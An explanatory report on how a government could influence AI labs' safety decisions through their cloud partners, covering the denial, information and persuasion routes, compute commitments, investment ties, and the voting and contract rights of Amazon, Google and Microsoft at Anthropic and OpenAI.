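# Cloud companies and government pressure on AI labs' safety decisions

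## What does it mean for a state to have leverage over an AI lab through its cloud partners?

A frontier lab trains AI models at or near the highest current capability; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A hyperscaler runs data centres on the largest scale and rents them out; the main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many frontier labs depend on hyperscalers for computing power, and often for capital and customers as well. The hyperscalers want contracts, licences and goodwill from governments, above all from the United States, where all three are based. A government that wants a lab to change course can therefore approach either the lab or the company that runs its computers.

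### Why labs rent, and what ties them to their landlords

To train a model, a lab runs calculations on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, often for months, adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model. After training, the lab still needs computing power ("compute") from similar chips to run the model for users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and another $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

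A lab could in principle build its own data centres, but AI developers often rent instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this. Building has a large upfront cost, and economies of scale favour companies that already build in bulk. The speed of growth is a further reason. The capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

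Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which uses "hyperscaler" slightly more broadly to include Meta and Oracle, estimates that the five US hyperscalers own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from companies of this kind. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Epoch AI presumes that it runs mostly on Google's chips. Pressure on Google is already pressure on DeepMind, so the question of leverage through a partner mainly concerns labs that rent their compute.

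Equity is one of four ties that can join such a lab to a hyperscaler. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported investments up to January 2025: $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. An investor can decline to invest again even if its stake carries no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the holders of its non-voting shares are primarily "strategic business partners".

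The supply of compute is a second tie between a lab and its cloud partners, and usually the strongest. Labs often make a compute commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount over several years. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay even if customers make little use of its models.

Hyperscalers also resell the labs' models to their own customers, as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock do with OpenAI's. The hyperscaler runs the model on its own machines. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI gets some of the revenue but has no operational control over that compute. If a partner stopped offering a model, the lab would lose sales, but the data centres where it does its research would not be affected.

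A lab and a large cloud company may serve the same government, sometimes with the lab's model running in the company's cloud. A government ruling against the lab then also affects its cloud partner. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's March 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk prevents the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their operations. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems.

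### Which decisions count

A safety decision is a lab's choice about whether, when and to whom to release a model, which safeguards to apply, and which uses to forbid. For example, if testers find that a new model can plan a cyberattack, the lab might delay its release for two months and then restrict access to security teams it has vetted.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly includes two safeguards and a forbidden use, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). The reported safeguards are that the models stay in the cloud and that OpenAI's security-cleared engineers work inside the Pentagon. The agreement also reportedly forbids using the models to direct fully autonomous weapons. Neither side has published the contract, so the reach of these terms remains uncertain.

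Many dealings between a lab and its cloud partners fall outside the definition because they don't change a safety decision. For example, a hyperscaler may be exercising considerable power when it pushes a lab to use its chips or accept a higher price, but this doesn't meet the definition if the lab's safety decisions stay the same.

### Three conditions

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision by imposing, or credibly threatening, harm that the party cannot easily avoid. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, traces the idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit the dependence this creates. When a state has to apply pressure through another company, it has leverage only if three conditions hold at once.

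The partner must be able to harm the lab, and its threat to do so must be believable. All four ties give it some means, from refusing new capacity to dropping a model from a catalogue. But a cloud company that cut off a large customer would lose revenue, and its shares in that customer might fall in value. The more the partner would lose, the less reason the lab has to fear that it will act on government pressure short of a legal order.

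The lab must also be unable to switch cloud providers easily. Market share is a poor guide to whether it can. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that determine a chokepoint's strength: switching costs, the time needed to qualify a new supplier, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity. FTC staff found that the cloud partnerships may raise switching costs through contract terms, such as exclusivity clauses, and through technical barriers.

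In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another from xAI, a rival lab, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI points out that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. The deal is evidence that a lab can find large amounts of compute outside the three main clouds, but may pay heavily for it in a tight market. Having several suppliers protects a lab less if the same government can pressure them all. The paper on AI as a transformation makes a similar point about hardware, where a second chip designer adds little security if both rely on the same factory.

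The government must also be able to get the cloud partner to act. It may have a law that compels the company, or it may only have favours to grant or refuse. A hyperscaler can have several matters before the same government at once, such as a defence contract, an export licence and a merger review. *Artificial Intelligence* describes a model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state extracts concessions by coordinating its threats across different kinds of economic relationships. Still, a large company with good lawyers can refuse an informal request, and the lab's dependence on that company then gives the government no leverage.

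### Three routes

One way a government can pressure a lab is to get its cloud partner to withhold compute, money or sales, or to threaten to do so (the denial route). For example, a lab might forbid the use of its model for choosing military targets. The defence ministry could then tell the lab's cloud company that it will lose its defence contracts unless it stops renting to the lab. If the lab has only six weeks of capacity elsewhere, it might drop the rule. In early 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, appeared to threaten something close to this when he spoke of barring the Pentagon's suppliers from "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) recounts.

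In the information route, a cloud partner tells a government what it knows about a lab's models, and the government acts on it. For example, a cloud company's staff might notice from usage records that a lab is training a model far larger than any it has announced. They could tell a regulator, who then demands the safety tests and holds up the release. This is technically plausible, since Heim and colleagues conclude that billing information and basic data on hardware use would probably let a provider recognise a frontier training run and measure its size. The same data would not reveal what material the lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. A partner that resells a lab's models or invests in the lab may learn more, since FTC staff found that these partnerships give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information.

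This route only partly fits the definition of leverage, because the government, not the partner, imposes the consequences on the lab. If an official asked or ordered the partner to report, the state has used the partner as an instrument. If the partner came forward unprompted, as a company might after finding a real danger, the government did not cause it to act, so the third condition is not met. In that case the state has a well-placed informant, which may matter just as much to the lab.

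In the persuasion route, a partner or investor worried about its own standing with a government urges the lab to give way. For example, an investor might be bidding for a national health service's cloud contract after the health minister has publicly criticised a lab for refusing to release a diagnostic model. Without hearing from anyone in government, the investor calls the lab's chief executive and suggests that now would be a good time to be flexible. If the lab refuses, it risks a cooler relationship with the investor and perhaps a smaller investment next year.

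Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by GZERO Media (2026) about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, thought government pressure could also make technology companies more cautious about working with the government. A cloud partner that fears the government might tell a lab to concede, or it might advise the lab to avoid government work altogether.

### Weaponized interdependence

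The denial and information routes closely resemble ideas in international relations theory. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states use global economic networks for coercion. Its premise is that new participants connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, because those nodes offer savings and access to other users, so most traffic eventually runs through a few hubs. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, and states later use them for coercion.

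Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a network hub. In the "chokepoint effect", the state limits or penalises others' use of the hub. In the "panopticon effect", it gathers information from what flows through the hub. Each requires the state to have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that position. The United States had both the jurisdiction and the institutions in finance. It also had jurisdiction over the internet companies and the means to demand their data, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them shut other states out.

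Their main case is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. When an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused and held out for most of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could issue enforceable subpoenas, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia, gave in. The Treasury's access to those records is their example of a panopticon. Their example of a chokepoint is from 2012, when a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union then prohibited the service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks.

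The denial route resembles Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, and the information route resembles their panopticon effect, with the hyperscaler in the role of SWIFT. They also described cloud providers as emerging hubs. But the comparison is inexact in places. A lab's reliance on two or three cloud providers looks much like ordinary bilateral dependence, which they distinguish from network power, though the concentration of chips in five American companies brings it closer to the latter. Their panopticon effect also works by compulsion or direct access, whereas a cloud company may volunteer what it knows. The persuasion route matches neither effect.

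Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whom Farrell and Newman set out to answer, argued that networks create dependence in both directions, which makes coercion less effective, and that unequal positions even out over time as new hubs appear. Applied to AI, this would mean that hyperscalers need the labs' business too much to be good instruments of state pressure, and that new suppliers will weaken their hold on the labs. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs are self-reinforcing, at least in the short to medium term.

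The largest difference is the target. The theory explains how a state reaches adversaries abroad, where its own laws are weak. When Washington presses OpenAI or Anthropic, the lab is subject to American law, just as the cloud company is.

### Telling leverage from coincidence

A government may complain to a lab's cloud provider in the same month that the lab changes a rule, even if the two events are unrelated. To judge whether the government had leverage through the provider, it helps to ask whether the lab's decision changed, whether the pressure passed through the provider, and whether the government could have got the same result by acting on the lab directly.

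The Iranian case shows how they work. Iran's foreign minister made lifting sanctions the condition for a nuclear agreement, and restoring access to SWIFT became a key part of the deal. The SWIFT ban therefore had some influence on Iran's decision, although Iran was under other sanctions at the same time. The pressure clearly went through SWIFT, whose chief executive said the European decision forced it to act. Farrell and Newman argue that direct action, closing only American and European markets to Iran, would have achieved far less because Iran could have turned to other financial partners.

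The US government can often put pressure on an American lab without going through its cloud partner. In June 2026 it imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such an order applies to the lab itself, so a government that can issue one does not need the partner to get its way, although the partner may still make the pressure quicker, quieter or better informed.

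The middle question can be hard to answer because companies give their own reasons for what they do. When the United States threatened to renew its restrictions in 2018, SWIFT dropped Iranian banks again and said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. A hyperscaler that stops offering a model may likewise cite security or commercial reasons, and these may be true.

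An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that leverage was absent. A lab can be able to resist pressure once but not a second time. It can also soften a safety rule before anyone asks, because it knows the government is a customer of its cloud provider. This kind of pressure leaves few documents, so a test that relies on recorded decisions will tend to miss it.

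## How much do AI labs and cloud companies depend on each other?

Anthropic and OpenAI are by far the largest customers for rented AI compute. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. There are also few large suppliers. Oracle and Microsoft each hold about $300 billion of these contracts, and Amazon holds $248 billion.

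The table below shows who invests in each lab, who supplies it and who sells its models. Anthropic's ties are the best documented because it had to publish a prospectus before its stock market listing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the company's supply and financing terms, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) updates them from a November amendment. The ownership percentages are Anthropic's own projections, reported in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its row relies on announcements and its partners' disclosures.

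| Lab | Investors and stakes | Money invested or promised | Compute commitments | Sales channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.7%, Google 13.7% (projected after listing, non-voting); Microsoft and Nvidia hold smaller sums | Amazon: $18bn, and up to $15bn more. Google: $2.55bn by January 2025, $10bn in 2026, and up to $20bn more. Nvidia: $10bn. Microsoft: $5bn | Google: at least $121.3bn. SpaceX: up to $120.5bn. Amazon: at least $110.0bn. Microsoft: at least $44.9bn | Direct; Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |
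| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% (October 2025); SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and others | Microsoft: $13.75bn by January 2025. Amazon: up to $50bn. SoftBank and Nvidia: $30bn each (all announced February 2026) | Oracle: about $300bn. Microsoft: $250bn. Amazon: about $138bn | Direct; Microsoft and Amazon clouds |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns it | Alphabet funds it | Google's own data centres | Google's products and cloud |
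| Meta | In-house | Meta funds it | Own data centres, plus $65.2bn of contracts with others | Mainly Meta's own products |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, in which Alphabet holds shares | SpaceX funds it | Own data centres, some of which it rents to Anthropic | Direct; Amazon's cloud |

### Investors that are also suppliers

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, to be released in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement. According to Zinner, Google will provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in certain compute contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts the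 funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion.

Because these conditions link investment to computing capacity, a dispute with Amazon over capacity could cause Anthropic to miss the milestones and lose both the investment and the chips.

The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has promised it $42 billion in loans that can be used only to pay the rent on that equipment. Rijo explains that Anthropic receives no cash. It issues Broadcom a note in place of each quarterly payment, and the debt accumulates interest at 9 per cent a year. Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips that labs rent, also both finances and supplies Anthropic, but less directly. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised Anthropic $10 billion in late 2025, while Microsoft promised $5 billion. The SpaceX data centres that Anthropic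 rents also run on Nvidia's chips.

Anthropic depends on its partners more for computing power than for money. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Partners would therefore have more influence over it by withholding data centres than by withholding a few billion dollars of investment.

OpenAI's partners overlap with Anthropic's. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left Microsoft with about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI committed $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud at the same time. In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of up to $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. AIStockWire gives only a combined figure of $248 billion for Amazon's contracts with the two labs, but subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138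 billion for OpenAI. Amazon is a large investor in both labs and a large supplier to them, and it also resells their models.

Labs whose parent companies own data centres don't depend on an outside cloud company in the same way, but their parents still trade with other labs and cloud companies. Meta has $65.2 billion of compute contracts with outside suppliers, and Amazon (2026) lists Meta among the customers that signed new cloud agreements in the autumn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sells compute to Anthropic and sells Grok models through Amazon. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December 2026. That would be about $37 billion a year, up from $15 billion a year in the original agreement.

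### How concentrated the commitments are

According to Kahn, Anthropic's October prospectus includes at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, of which at least $389.9 billion goes to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI arm. That is about 82 per cent of the total.

That figure combines minimum sums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft with a maximum of $120.5 billion for SpaceX, since either side can leave the SpaceX deal at 90 days' notice from early 2027. The three hyperscalers account for $269.4 billion, about 57 per cent of the total.

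The share also depends on what counts as compute. Kahn puts Anthropic's commitments at up to $750 billion once chip leases are included. The November amendment raised Google's minimum from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, and by Sean's count it brought everything Anthropic has signed for, including other infrastructure, to $895.4 billion. The three hyperscalers' minimums are 31 per cent of that total, a share that probably understates how much Anthropic relies on Google. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and all of it uses TPUs, the chips Google designs. Anthropic estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, but leaves this out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, pricing and deployment.

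OpenAI's spending commitments look more concentrated than Anthropic's. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon account for about $688 billion of the $730.4 billion in OpenAI commitments counted by AIStockWire, or roughly 94 per cent. That total takes contracts at face value, including optional amounts up to a cap. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it is unclear how much of this spending OpenAI could cancel.

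### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Kahn reports that many of its own customers' contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. By October, it had committed to spending about 44 times that amount with its cloud suppliers.

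This mismatch makes an interruption expensive. If a cloud company cut off a lab for two weeks, a bank whose software relies on the lab's model would have to switch to a rival's model, and it might not switch back. When service resumed, the lab would owe the same minimum payments but have fewer customers to cover them. Its next model would also be delayed, because its training run would stop for two weeks while competitors continued theirs.

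Losing access to cloud companies' marketplaces could hurt an AI lab financially even if every data centre kept running. Sales through these marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as EconoTimes reports, compared with 11 per cent in 2023. The marketplaces bill the customer, collect the money and pass it on after taking a fee. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Without 44 per cent of that revenue, it would have had about $9.5 billion, slightly less than it spent on compute and infrastructure.

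The real loss would be smaller than this. Many customers would buy from Anthropic directly, and Anthropic would save the marketplaces' fees, which it includes in its revenue and then deducts as a sales cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic's customer base has also broadened. McEachran (2026) notes in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that its two biggest customers each supplied 12 per cent of revenue in 2025, but no customer supplied more than 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

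Anthropic could also pay its bills through a bad year. Sean calculates that $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months from the end of September, when it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. But it could not use that money to replace missing machines quickly. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. A lab that suddenly needed a large block of chips would be competing with those customers.

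OpenAI's commitments also far exceed its revenue, perhaps by a larger multiple than Anthropic's. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. By AIStockWire's count, its commitments are more than 14 times that, while Anthropic's are about ten times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Part of the difference comes from accounting, since Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue and OpenAI does not.

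### What the cloud companies would lose

A cloud company's backlog is the value of signed orders it has not yet delivered. By this measure, the large cloud companies depend heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment alone equals about 19 per cent of it, by Sean's calculation. Adding OpenAI's contracts would raise the two labs' share to at most 43 per cent, and the true share may be lower because some of the contract value may be optional or already delivered. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog.

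Current revenue gives a very different picture. In a later piece, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier with that supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai (a smaller cloud company) | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Alphabet | 4.1% |
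| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

The shares are larger when measured against cloud revenue alone, without Google's advertising and Amazon's shops. Anthropic's minimum spending with Google averages $16.5 billion a year. Google Cloud took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), so the minimum is about 13 per cent of its annual revenue at that rate. The minimum with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, about 6 per cent of AWS's revenue. Anthropic may spend well above these minimums, but even at twice the minimums, neither company would lose most of its cloud business if Anthropic left.

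The backlog figures are so much higher because they cover revenue further into the future. Most cloud customers sign contracts for a few years at a time, whereas the labs have signed for seven to ten. The labs therefore matter more to the hyperscalers' future growth than to their current income.

Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years. A 10% fall in the stake's value would give Amazon a paper loss of about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum purchases.

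Such stakes have also had a large effect on reported profits. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Alphabet gained $99.03 billion in the second quarter from its holdings in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Alphabet then recorded a loss of $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

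These are changes in estimated value, not money that either company can spend on data centres, and the estimates are uncertain. Part of Amazon's stake is in notes, which are loans that can convert into Anthropic shares. On the same day in September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

Shareholders in the suppliers react to news about the labs. When the report of OpenAI's lower revenue figure appeared on October 8, shares in Oracle fell 6 per cent and shares in CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, fell 8 per cent during the day. The timing suggests that investors see these companies' prospects as tied to OpenAI's, though it doesn't prove that the report caused the whole fall.

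Cloud companies depend less on reselling the labs' models. Anthropic's marketplace sales came to about $14.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which the cloud companies kept only their fees. They also gain when customers who come for a model buy storage and other services. But Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. If Anthropic's models were no longer available there, some customers would choose another model and stay with Amazon.

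### A break in one year and in five

If a lab and a hyperscaler cut all ties, the lab would probably lose more in the first year. It would have to find capacity when little is available and move its models to other data centres, which might use different chips. Some of its customers would leave in the meantime. If the hyperscaler had broken the contract, the lab could stop paying it but would still owe its other suppliers. The hyperscaler would lose a few per cent of its revenue and could rent most of the empty machines to someone else. Its largest immediate loss would be the fall in value of any stake it held in the lab.

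Smaller suppliers depend more on individual labs. SpaceX would lose business equal to 63 per cent of its revenue if Anthropic left, although it could look for other tenants. About $300 billion of Oracle's business depends on OpenAI, and it would be hard to find another customer that wanted to buy that much.

Over five years the losses would be more even, because the hyperscalers are spending now on capacity that they expect the labs to pay for later. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, mostly on AI data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cash flow after investment was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and its cash flow after investment was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).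 If Anthropic or OpenAI left in the second year, these companies could have data centres built for orders that no longer existed, while the lab would have had time to find other suppliers.

Losing a lab would hurt the hyperscalers less if other labs could take its place. Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality to exist within two or three years, with most businesses using several of them. If he is right, a cloud company would not need any particular lab, because it could sell the same computing power to run a competitor's model. Jassy has an interest in this forecast, since Bedrock's appeal is that it offers a choice of models. At present, though, two labs account for 89 per cent of the commitments that AIStockWire counts, and no other buyer comes close to replacing either of them.

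A large cloud company under government pressure is more likely to take smaller steps than to break with a lab completely. It could give another customer priority for new capacity it hasn't yet promised to the lab, or delay further investment in the lab. Because so many customers are waiting for chips, either step might do the cloud company little harm, but it could delay the lab's next model by months.

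## What do the investment and cloud contracts let a partner decide?

A partner could get a say in a lab's safety decisions through voting shares, a board seat or a contract clause. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. Contract revisions have greatly narrowed Microsoft's rights at OpenAI, which once included a part in reviewing new models before release. Both labs also depend on ordinary supply terms, such as when a cloud company may suspend service, and these could matter more in a dispute than any vote.

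### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how they divide money and votes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
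| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Those shares are also Class N, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

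Buying more of this stock doesn't bring a partner closer to control, because the shares carry no vote on who sits on the board. An ownership cap stops Amazon from converting all of its loans to Anthropic into shares. Amazon could waive the cap and convert the full amount, which would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent, but it would still have no such vote.

The exception for votes that the law requires is narrow. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a change to the company's charter that would harm that class's rights. Amazon and Google could use such a vote to protect the value of their shares, but it doesn't cover decisions about models.

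When a partner sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally becomes a Class A share, so the buyer gets a vote that the partner could not cast. The Class A shares together never have more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many there are.

The founders' single Class F share carries the remaining votes. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

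This general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and its members also include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so a partner has no say in who joins the trust.

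The trust influences safety decisions indirectly, by choosing directors for the board, which oversees the chief executive and can replace him. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which leaves the founders in charge for now. If enough founders left, the trust would run the company. He doubts it would put safety first, because he sees the trustees as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

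### Board seats and observers

Cloud partners had no seats on Anthropic's board before the listing either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who elected each director as of early October. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders, and investors with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected three more directors and had one seat left to fill. The preferred shares that Google and Amazon bought in 2026 were non-voting, so they gave neither company a vote for the investors' seat.

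An older version of Anthropic's charter shows how an investor can get a veto that outsiders know little about. For certain matters, the company needed approval from either 61 per cent of its directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. A secret agreement listed those matters. loops found that the charter in force in October no longer contained this rule.

Press reports disagree about whether any partner has a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but doesn't vote. Court documents from 2025, summarised by Data Center Dynamics, showed that Google had no votes, board seats or observer rights. Amazon's position is less clear. Its shares don't let it elect a director, but it could still have an observer, because a company can grant that right by contract.

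A board observer seat would mostly give a partner information. The observer might learn of a planned release months ahead, and of any disagreement about its safety, but would have no power to stop it. Microsoft obtained such a seat at OpenAI after the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024.

### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology. It later obtained licences to use OpenAI's models. These rights covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

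The table shows how the main terms have changed since then.

| Right | Before October 2025 | October 2025 revision | April 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying compute | Exclusive; from January 2025, first refusal on new capacity | First refusal removed | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" |
| Selling model access to developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud | Still mainly through Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Through any cloud |
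| Licence to models and products | Ends with AGI | Runs through 2032, even after AGI | Runs through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Continue until AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | Apparently no longer relevant |

The AGI clause gave OpenAI a way to cut Microsoft off from its most powerful future models. That might have been useful for safety if OpenAI had wanted to keep such a model under its own control. But billions of dollars depended on the technical judgement of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so each company had a financial reason to dispute it. Under the October 2025 revision, OpenAI's board could no longer make that judgement without a panel, and Microsoft would keep its licence whatever the panel found.

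On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Willison (2026) compares this with their announcement of 27 April, under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". He concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The contract isn't public, but with a fixed end date for the licence and payments that don't depend on technical progress, a declaration of AGI would change little.

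The April revision also ended Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Exclusivity never let Microsoft set OpenAI's safety rules, but it made a refusal by Microsoft to carry a model more serious. If a lab can sell to developers through only one outside cloud, that company's refusal blocks all sales of that model to developers through outside clouds. Microsoft was also reluctant to enforce its rights. According to Directions on Microsoft, it hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action.

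OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, but the total is now capped at an undisclosed amount. The payments give Microsoft a reason to want more releases but no power to order them. That reason becomes weaker once the payments reach the cap, although Microsoft would still benefit as a shareholder. Microsoft's stake doesn't let it choose the board, because the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appoints the directors.

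Microsoft's licence comes closer to letting it make a safety decision, because Microsoft can offer OpenAI's models in its own products. If OpenAI withheld a model from ChatGPT while it worked on safeguards, its power to stop Microsoft from offering that model would depend on terms the companies haven't published. In their October 2025 announcement, the companies said only that Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI came with "appropriate safety guardrails".

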